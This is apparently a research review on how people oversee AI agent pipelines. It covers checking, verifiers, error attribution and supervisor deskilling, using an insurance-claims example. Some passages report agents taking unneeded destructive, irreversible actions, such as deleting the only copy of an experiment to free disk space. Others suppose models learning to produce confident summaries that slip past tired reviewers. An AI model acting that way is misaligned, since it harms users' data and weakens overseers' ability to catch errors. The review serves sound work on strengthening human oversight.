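| Easiest defect to find | 75% |

Skill in Python predicted success, but experience with agentic tools did not. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were no more thorough or effective than those who rarely did. A study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit from such experience, and the beginners' rate amounts to two defects out of 12. Even so, an insurer choosing someone to check claims should probably value knowledge of insurance over experience with agents.

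Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed another usually rated their checking as more thorough for the one they caught.

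Few of the failures happened because participants didn't check at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests. In 23 of these, they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task. (Participants resolved the defects in the other two cases in different ways.) The task-specific checks produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those and misread the evidence on the screen in the other five. They fixed the defect in 26 cases.

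One function was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. It still gave the right result on the supplied example. A participant could have found the error by entering one charge and an equal refund, because the balance would not have been zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with this particular function, and an instruction to "check the code" doesn't require that.

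Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference makes slow reading look more valuable than it was. After seeing their first-round results, participants didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognised many more of the defects. Practice may explain part of this improvement, since everyone got the same feedback.

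A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks.

If the insurer's checker recognised 39% of wrong claims, a true error rate of 3% would look like 1.2%. The insurer would then need to check about 250 claims, rather than 99, for a 95% chance of noticing at least one error. But the 39% figure comes from six small programming defects, with rates ranging from 8% to 75%, so the insurer can't rely on it for insurance claims. It can measure its own checker's rate by hiding known errors in the sample, as it can with approval requests.

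### How the display of a trace affects checking

Better software might help people notice errors they now miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool for web-browsing agents, presents its work. The standard display lists every step with text and screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 people used this display while the agent worked out, among other things, whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

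In the second study, 12 people judged finished answers with the help of three different summaries.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

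Some of the difference may be due to the questions, which varied between summaries. But people's explanations fit the numbers, since those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Someone reading a flowchart can easily see that an agent visited a sensible website but will have trouble telling that it misread the page.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged answers with this display and with the standard one. Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display, at 77% compared with 73%. Participants took 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the standard one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain in accuracy came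 from accepting two more right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the standard one (3.6).

The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong to say it had been met. A checklist for the burst-pipe claim would show a tick beside "policy in force on the date of the damage", because the claim record had the wrong date. The list of assumptions would be more useful if it included "used the date of the message as the date of the damage". The insurer should use a program that awards ticks only after it has compared the record with the original evidence, and that marks everything else as unchecked.

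### What a passed test establishes

A passed test shows only that the work had one property in one case. The burst-pipe claim passed the check that its recorded date fell within the policy period, but the policy still didn't cover the damage. Supervisors can guard against such errors by spelling out exactly what each passed test confirms, which the developers who took passing tests as proof of correct code had not done.

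Passing the tests is reassuring only if they catch most errors, and a similar limit applies when an agent's written reasoning shows no problems. If the tests catch 10% of the insurer's wrong claims, the error rate among claims that pass falls only from 3% to 2.7%.

Tests work best when a program can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic ways of grading 120 finished computer tasks with human verdicts. A program that read the final state of the software matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a language model that judged from the agent's record matched it on 95. Some mistakes were tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. The insurer should likewise check a transfer in the bank's records rather than in the payment agent's confirmation.

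Agents can reach the correct final state and still do damage along the way. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The project passed its check, but the folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Across all the runs, they found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. A simple search for dangerous commands missed 77% of these actions. Someone therefore needs to read everything the agents did on some of the sampled claims, including claims where the payment was right.

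Many companies now let agents write the tests too, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both the work and the tests. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to check other agents' solutions but left out a permitted tool, so the program rejected a valid solution. The agent had tested the program, but its tests missed the same case.

People don't reliably catch such mistakes. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when the code runs. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were similarly confident about both kinds. Adding plain-language explanations didn't help overall.

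The insurer also shouldn't ask a model which of its rules a program can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested this with rules from a working credit agent. Every model tended to misclassify rules that need judgment as ones a program could check, and the models tended to make the same mistakes. The test included only 24 rules that need judgment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A claims expert who knows that "reasonable precautions against frost" needs a person to interpret it can decide in advance which rules a program can check.

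### Verifiers with the same blind spot

A verifier that catches 90% of the insurer's 56 faulty claims a day still misses about six. Adding a second with the same catch rate would reduce that to about one every two days if the two made their mistakes independently.

Now suppose that three of the 56 contain a misreading that every copy of the model shares, and that each verifier catches 95% of the other 53. One verifier misses about six. Two miss about three, and ten also miss about three, because no copy catches the shared misreading. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives this limit mathematically and concludes that a verifier can be excellent at finding random errors but poor at finding the ones its own pipeline tends to make. The insurer should therefore test its verifiers on real past mistakes rather than invented ones.

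Using a different model helps, but the evidence conflicts on how much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of the problems that either one found. The paper also cites earlier work in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot. But when models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic checked agents' work in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), their errors overlapped by only 16% in research tasks and 21% in coding. These papers measure overlap in different ways on different tasks, so the insurer would have to compare two models' errors on its own claims.

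Giving a verifier different evidence can matter more than using a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge adds the most when it reads something the first agent did not use, and gives the example of an agent and a judge that agree because both rely on the same outdated source. If the damage agent and its verifier both use last year's price list, they will agree on the wrong price even if their models come from different companies. Giving the verifier this year's list would expose the mistake.

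### Tracing a wrong payment to its first cause

Suppose the random sample includes claim 1904, for a floor ruined by a burst washing machine hose. The insurer paid €1,850 but should have paid €1,150. The supervisor works backwards from the payment and checks at each handoff whether the output was right given the input.

| Step | What it received | What it produced | Right, given its input? |
|---|---|---|---|
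| Customer letter | A payment of €1,850 | A letter explaining the payment | Yes |
| Payment | An estimate of €2,150 and a deductible of €300 | €1,850 | Yes |
| Damage estimate | Photographs and a repair quote | €2,150 | Yes |
| Policy check | A claim record with the date 28 May, and the contract | A deductible of €300 | Yes, because it rose to €1,000 only on 1 June |
| Intake | A message mentioning a damp patch on 28 May and a burst hose on 3 June | 28 May as the date of the damage | No |

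The intake agent chose the wrong date, so the search should continue to its instructions, which include the sentence "If a message gives several dates, use the earliest." The supervisor added that sentence two weeks ago, after answering the same question about dates a dozen times a day. The agent followed the supervisor's rule, which was the original cause of the wrong payment.

This explanation is so far only plausible, but the supervisor can test it. They change the date to 3 June and rerun the claim from the policy check, with payments and letters switched off. If the deductible becomes €1,000 and the payment €1,150, the explanation holds. They should repeat both versions a few times, as ReplayRCA did.

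Tracing an error depends on a record of what each agent received. A log of outputs alone would show that the intake agent produced "28 May", but not the customer's message or the instruction that explains the choice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined an earlier collection of 184 failed runs and concluded that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of them from outputs alone.

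Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who assembled that collection, define the decisive error in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Chen, Wang and colleagues make an exception when a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake, and blame that agent instead. If the insurer had told a verifier to compare every date with the customer's message, Chen, Wang and colleagues would blame the verifier for claim 1904, while Zhang, Yin and colleagues would blame intake.

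A supervisor doesn't have to choose between the two steps, because fixing either one would have prevented the wrong payment. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows a failed run to have several steps that caused the failure. Other runs have no decisive step because the failure builds up gradually, as it did in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

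### How well automatic attribution works

Tracing errors by hand is slow. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling Zhang and colleagues' 184 runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. In 2025, the best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) returned to the same runs with newer models. Their method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards through that map. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film while comparing two lists, and the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The map connected these three steps, and a comparison with the table showed that the second agent had made the mistake.

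| Runs and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's 184 runs, best result in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| The same runs in 2026, one reading of the whole trace | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| The same runs in 2026, following dependencies | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and Wang's 220 runs, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same runs, with inputs and system details | 66% | 30% |
| The same runs, with the option of rerunning steps | 67% | 33% |
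| Rahman's long software runs, best model | not measured | 26.8% |
| Rahman's long computer-use runs, best model | not measured | 32.3% |

The rows for Zhang's runs suggest that the method mattered more than the model. A 2026 model that read the whole trace once was barely better at finding the exact step than the 2025 systems. But the advantage of the more elaborate method almost disappears for a supervisor who will read the steps around the suspected one anyway. The elaborate method came within three steps of the mistake in 71.7% of the runs, compared with 68.5% for the single reading. *CoLFA* (2026) also reports that methods that search and verify use many more tokens for fairly small gains in accuracy.

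High scores on tests of error attribution can be misleading. To get many labelled failures, some researchers insert errors into good runs, and the insertions can leave clues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, without comparing steps. On one collection, it found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read the run so far, found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. An insurer buying an attribution tool should therefore ask how it performs on natural failures.

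The insurer can use such a tool to decide where to start reading, then rerun the suspected step to check the tool's suggestion. For claim 1904, a good tool would identify the intake agent. That would count as correct in these studies, but the supervisor would still have to find out that the agent was following a bad instruction.

### Changing the pipeline

The supervisor then has to find the other customers affected by the rule. Suppose that, in the ten working days since the rule was introduced, 120 claims mentioned several dates. A program can recalculate each payment using each date in the message and list the claims where the choice of date changes the amount. If it lists 20, reading them takes three hours at nine minutes each. If 15 of those payments turn out to be wrong, the insurer can correct them, including any that were too low.

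Deleting the rule would bring back the dozen daily questions that led to it, and about 108 minutes of work a day. With a narrower change, the orchestrator can run the policy check with each date and ask a person only when the results differ, which happens about twice a day and takes 18 minutes in total. The intake agent is now instructed to record every date and what happened on it, rather than choose one.

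Before the change goes live, the insurer adds claim 1904 and several of the others to the set of past claims it uses for trial runs. It then needs to rerun the whole set, as it does after any change to an agent's instructions. Better diagnoses can also improve agents more generally. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system without them.

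To check whether the repair worked, the supervisor should sample claims with several dates. The old rule got 15 of 120 such claims wrong (12.5%), so 23 correct ones in a row would be unlikely if nothing had improved. The pipeline produces 23 of these claims in about two days. A random sample of all claims would be a poor test because the repair removes only one or two of the 12 wrong claims a day, lowering the overall error rate from 3% to about 2.6%. At six claims a day, the supervisor could sample for years without detecting that difference.

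## Which abilities matter, and how they are learned and lost

The supervisor who traced the wrong payment on claim 1904 had to know how deductibles work, which questions to ask about the date, and how to rerun a claim from partway through. An insurer that wants a second supervisor for car claims could therefore look for a former claims handler, an experienced team leader, or someone who already works with agents every day. Nobody seems to have compared the three on the same pipeline, but the available evidence favours the claims handler.

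### Knowledge of the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated on a five-point scale how well the user knew the task. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user usually corrected the agent or was corrected by it. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python, but knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to enforce, counted as an expert.

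A session was a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. "Trouble" meant an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
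| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts only) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failure after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates are for sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and users from the same broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so users got most of the benefit from a working grasp of the subject.

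Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, possibly because they are good at directing agents, or just because they are more likely to write "yes, that's what I wanted", which counts as evidence of success.

The same problem affects the main result, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. Suppose novices and experts both succeed in 60% of sessions, but experts leave hard evidence in half of their successful sessions, perhaps because they ask for tests, and novices in a quarter. Verified success would then be 30% for experts and 15% for novices, which is about the gap Anthropic found, even though both groups succeeded equally often. A session that goes badly can also make its user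 look like a novice, since the agent has more to correct.

Novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, so that requirement can't explain the whole gap. But a model that treats fluent instructions as a sign of expertise may also treat them as a sign of success. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic records and a strong reference model, which agreed on most sessions, though two models can share a bias. The study also left out unguided runs, so it mostly describes one person working with one agent, and it can't detect errors that neither of them noticed.

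An experiment that measured knowledge and results separately supports part of the finding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming and then asked them to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, while the others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it.

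Among students who used the agent, low and high scorers on the quiz built equally accurate games, but the low scorers understood their code much less. In the chatbot group, students with higher quiz scores tended to build better games. An agent can therefore hide a user's lack of knowledge as long as its work is good. In the experiment on silent defects, where the agent's work was sometimes wrong, Python skill predicted who fixed the defects, but experience with agentic tools did not.

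Two supervisors at the insurer might both run pipelines with a 3% error rate, although only one would recognise a wrong deductible. The company can't tell them apart by looking at finished claims.

### Skill at leading others

Directing AI agents resembles managing staff, so a good manager might also supervise agents well. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested how far the two skills overlap. They registered their main predictions in advance and recruited 249 people to lead small teams through puzzles, such as finding the fault in a machine.

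Each team had a leader and three followers. Everyone received eight clues, half of which nobody else had, and the followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to get the followers' clues, combine them with their own and divide 100 points among five possible answers. Every leader did this with six human teams and with six teams of agents running on GPT-4o. The researchers assigned the human followers at random, so if a leader's teams kept doing better than expected, the leader was probably the reason.

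People who led agents well also tended to lead humans well. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Part of this could come from being good at puzzles, but adjusting for skills such as solving similar puzzles alone only lowered the correlation to 0.52, or 0.69 with the correction. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below.

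Good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams, and said "we" and "us" more often, but they didn't write more words overall. A cheerful tone clearly helped with people, but its benefit was less clear with agents. Together, these five measures accounted for only about 8% of the differences between leaders of agents, so teaching supervisors to ask more questions might achieve little. The best single predictor of a leader's results was how well they solved such a puzzle alone, which is again a form of knowing the task.

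Overconfident people were more willing to lead a team of agents (a correlation of 0.29). An insurer that asks for volunteers may therefore get people who overrate themselves.

The experiment provides little evidence about supervising a pipeline for a whole day. The followers' clues were accurate, if sometimes irrelevant, and no agent acted by itself, spent money or claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Leaders never had to stay alert for hours while nothing went wrong. The puzzles also required no outside knowledge, so the experiment couldn't show whether a claims handler would do better than a manager from another industry. Weidmann and colleagues say the next step is to compare test scores with leadership at work.

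The test does cover one part of the supervisor's job, which is getting agents to share what they know. Agents often fail to pass on information, so a supervisor may need to ask which document gives the date of the damage, much as someone taking the test draws out a clue. The version with agents cost $23 per person, compared with $114 for the version with people, so an insurer could afford to use a similar test as one part of selecting supervisors.

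### Familiarity with the tools

A supervisor needs to know what the agents can do, as some failed requests in the AGDebugger study showed. But this knowledge applies to only one system and goes out of date when the company changes that system. A claims handler can probably learn it in days or weeks, whereas a skilled user of agents would need much longer to learn how insurers settle claims.

The insurer should therefore start with people who know claims, prefer those who question others well, and teach them the tools. It will then have to keep their knowledge of claims from fading.

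### The argument that oversight erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires. Agents take over work that gave people practice in looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting first impressions. With less practice, people get worse at all three and rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting a summary because it is fluent. They describe this as "oversight degrades the overseer", an extension of Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

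Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't document a case of it. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later models on it. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make scrutiny even harder.

Direct evidence for the main argument would require testing the same supervisors without their agents, before and after months of supervising a pipeline. Such studies are hard to find, and the existing evidence comes from short experiments with AI assistants and from other professions.

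### Experiments with AI assistants

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a supervisor most needs. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

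People's scores varied greatly with how they used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
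| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may simply have asked better questions. If the approach itself helps people learn, a supervisor could delegate the work and still learn from it by asking about the result.

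Other experiments have measured how people perform after AI assistance is removed. In a reading task in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI solved 76% of problems once they had to work alone, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. The people who had used AI also skipped more problems. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in logic puzzles, where people with cheap access to AI improved less than people without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

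*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite. Students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of these conflicting trials. People who asked for explanations or hints generally kept or improved their skills, while those who asked for finished answers tended to do worse, though here too people had chosen how to use the AI.

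Balepur and colleagues tested an agent, so their experiment is closer to a supervisor's work than studies of chat assistants are. Students who used the agent understood their own code much less well than those who used a chatbot, even though they could review every edit and read a summary of it. Those who pasted in the instructions as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. Many students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

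These experiments show that people can learn less about a task when AI does it for them. The experiments lasted from under an hour to about a week, so they can't show whether someone with ten years of experience in claims would lose their skill.

### Evidence from medicine and aviation

Doctors are the closest available comparison. During a colonoscopy, software can mark suspected polyps (growths that may become cancerous) on the doctor's screen. After Polish clinics introduced such software, doctors found an adenoma, a common type of polyp, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) considers this a warning sign rather than proof, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison. The patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

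A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
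| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

Both studies may be right. The Polish researchers looked at examinations done without AI by doctors who were still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people go back to working without AI. That offers little reassurance to the insurer, whose supervisor is more like the Polish doctors, working with agents almost all day and taking over a claim only now and then.

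The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Supervisors of agents may also lose more skill than the colonoscopy results suggest, because a doctor using AI still carries out the whole examination, while a supervisor may go months without personally settling a claim.

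Research on skills that people stop using is more consistent. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites an analysis of earlier studies in which skill loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. By then, the average person performed about as well as someone in the bottom tenth had just after training. Mental skills that depend on accuracy faded faster than physical ones that depend on speed.

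Pilots show the same pattern. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience was. In other research, pilots who relied on automation retained their skill at controlling the aircraft better than their skill at the thinking that manual flight requires. Judging a claim is mostly thinking, so supervisors may be at risk of a similar decline. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a supervisor who reads difficult claims all day gets more relevant practice than a pilot watching an autopilot.

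### Why a company may let skill decline

Gan and Gan also explain why a sensible company might let its staff's skills decline. When an automatic checker improves, skilled staff add less while it is working, so the company has less reason to pay for practice. In their simulation, a better checker raises the share of errors caught during normal operation from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the company with the better checker stops routine practice, and if the checker fails, its staff at first catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% if the weaker checker fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't come from a real company.

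Training that starts after a failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. Suppose the insurer's staff need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors without the verifier, they lose 10% of their skill each month, and new training takes four months to help. They would need to start with a skill level of about 1.37, because 1.37 × 0.9³ is about 1.

During a failure, the insurer can also stop more claims. In the simulation, staff who catch 21.5% of errors while stopping 5% of sound cases would catch 50.6% if they stopped 20% of sound cases. The insurer would then hold about 69 of its 344 sound claims each day instead of 17. It can manage that for a few days if customers can wait.

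### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also cite people's reports of losing focus, and early evidence of weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither the reports nor the brain evidence shows that supervisors catch fewer errors, and the Norwegian results give the objection some support. People could plausibly adapt if they regularly returned to unaided work, but most pipelines don't provide for that.

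Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools can help, but they argue that a person needs judgment to use an explanation, and that no display will help someone who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject. The trial of ParallelPilot partly supports their argument, since people kept track of their agents more easily but several felt they understood the work less.

A more radical objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, and that training agents on people's preferences works badly if those people have stopped reading carefully. The objection doesn't yet apply to the insurer, because its agents still make mistakes on 14% of claims and someone has to be able to recognise them.

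### How to train supervisors

Telling people about the problem doesn't seem to be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in how AI works. Practice with feedback is more promising. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical simulations that let people practise a specific skill repeatedly produced better results than traditional clinical training. People in the silent-defect experiment also improved after feedback, though practice alone may explain part of the improvement.

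The insurer could build practice runs from past claims on a copy of the pipeline, with payments and letters switched off. A session of 30 claims might contain four planted errors, close to the real rate of 14%. One claim could have the date of the message instead of the date of the damage, and another could use a price from last year's list. The session should also include strange-looking claims that are correct, because a supervisor has to learn to leave those alone. Afterwards, the trainer would show which piece of evidence would have exposed each error, since knowing only how many errors they missed doesn't teach supervisors how to find them.

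The insurer hides known errors in everyday work to measure its reviewers. These errors can also show when a supervisor needs help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or more training for anyone who starts to miss them. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a company could misuse in performance reviews. A supervisor who expects punishment for every miss will also begin to halt everything.

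Supervisors should handle some claims without agents as well. If a claim takes 30 minutes by hand, a supervisor can handle eight in half a day a week, or about 100 in three months. A colleague would have to take over about 27 escalations during that half-day. Each claim can also serve as an independent check on the pipeline, which partly makes up for the lost time, if the insurer draws the claims at random from the day's work and the supervisor records a decision before seeing the agents' decision. Some claims should be difficult, because easy ones alone won't prepare supervisors for those that agents escalate.

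Other professions set a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep active status, and one who doesn't has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. A company also has to record how much people practice. US regulators encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulators weren't well placed to determine how often pilots did.

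Rotation can combine practice with rest. Two supervisors could alternate weekly between running the pipeline and settling unusual claims by hand. This works only with good notes, because the person taking over will know less about the open cases. Weekly changes would probably suit the insurer better than daily ones, since most claims take more than a day to resolve when someone has to ask the customer something.

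Trials of these methods with people who supervise agents are hard to find and may not exist. Mitchell and colleagues propose planted errors, unaided practice and rotation but don't test them. Gan and Gan propose a long-term study but haven't run it. A company with 60 supervisors could test monthly practice by randomly choosing 30 to start now and having the rest start six months later. Before the second group starts, the company would compare how well the two groups find errors without help.

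### How to test supervisors

Finished output and a supervisor's own confidence are poor measures of supervisory skill, as the programming experiments showed. Counting only the errors a person catches doesn't work either, because someone who rejects every claim would get a perfect score.

A fair test also counts the sound claims that a supervisor stops. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure called *d′* ("d prime"):

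*d′* = *z*(share of faulty claims stopped) − *z*(share of sound claims stopped),

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. Suppose two candidates take the test, and the insurer applies their results to its 56 faulty and 344 sound claims a day.

| | Faulty claims stopped | Sound claims stopped | *d′* | Claims stopped per day |
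|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | 188 |
| Candidate B | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 56 |

Candidate A catches more errors but would create 28 hours of review a day at nine minutes per claim. Candidate B is better at telling faulty claims from sound ones. Assuming the usual model behind *d′* holds, if B became as cautious as A and stopped 40% of sound claims, it would catch about 97% of the faulty ones. The insurer can easily ask B to be more cautious, but A would need training to distinguish faulty claims from sound ones better.

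The test needs many claims. With 100 faulty and 100 sound ones, *d′* has a margin of error of about 0.5, so chance could just about explain even the gap between these two candidates. At 20 minutes per claim, 200 claims take 67 hours. That is too long for a job interview, but an existing supervisor could check about three a day over three months. A shorter test can still identify someone who misses almost everything.

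The insurer should test people with and without the verifier. Suppose the supervisor alone has a *d′* of 1.5 and the verifier alone has 2. If they notice different things, together they should reach √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5, and catch about 80% of errors while stopping 5% of sound claims. If they reach only 2, they catch 64%, the same as the verifier alone. The supervisor may be deferring to the verifier, or both may rely on the same evidence. Some of the shortfall can also occur because the verifier reports only "pass" or "fail" and not how sure it is.

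Whoever runs an unaided test has to check that people aren't using AI. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. After a warning, about 25% still did. The researchers had to switch to a platform that allowed screen recording.

A test on finished claims doesn't show whether a supervisor steps in at the right time. To test this, the insurer could adapt the replay method that Canale and Soulis used on AI supervisors. The best two of the five models they tested reasoned at much greater length before each decision than the worst one. Five models are too few to show that the extra reasoning helped, but a test for people should at least allow as much time per decision as the real job does.

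### A table of competences

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work, and that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. So none of the evidence below is strong. "Moderate" evidence means at least one study measured the ability in people and linked it to results on a related task. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect, conflicting or based on very few people.

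| Competence | What an observer would see | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Recognises a wrong deductible without help and can point to the clause that proves it | Moderate: predicted who fixed silent defects, and who succeeded in Anthropic's less reliable data |
| Questioning agents | Asks which document supports a fact and draws out information that an agent did not pass on | Moderate for short puzzles; untested on long runs |
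| Planning and delegating | Tries a plan on awkward past cases and defines "done" so that a program can test it | Weak: better instructions helped agents in small tests, but nobody measured the planners' skill |
| Setting limits | Forbids whatever a role doesn't need and caps possible losses in the payment system | Weak: an experiment showed that people write poor rules, not what makes someone good at it |
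| Checking finished work | Thinks of the error that would matter most and devises a check that would expose it | Moderate: people who resolved silent defects usually had evidence from such a check |
| Timing interventions | Stops harmful runs early and leaves sound ones alone | Weak: the best-controlled tests used AI supervisors |
| Tracing errors | Reruns a claim from the suspected step before changing an instruction | Weak: only two of eight people in a small study steered a failed run to the right answer |
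| Judging one's own performance | Predicts their own test score fairly well and asks for a second reader when tired | Weak: accurate self-assessment had only a slight link with leading agents well |
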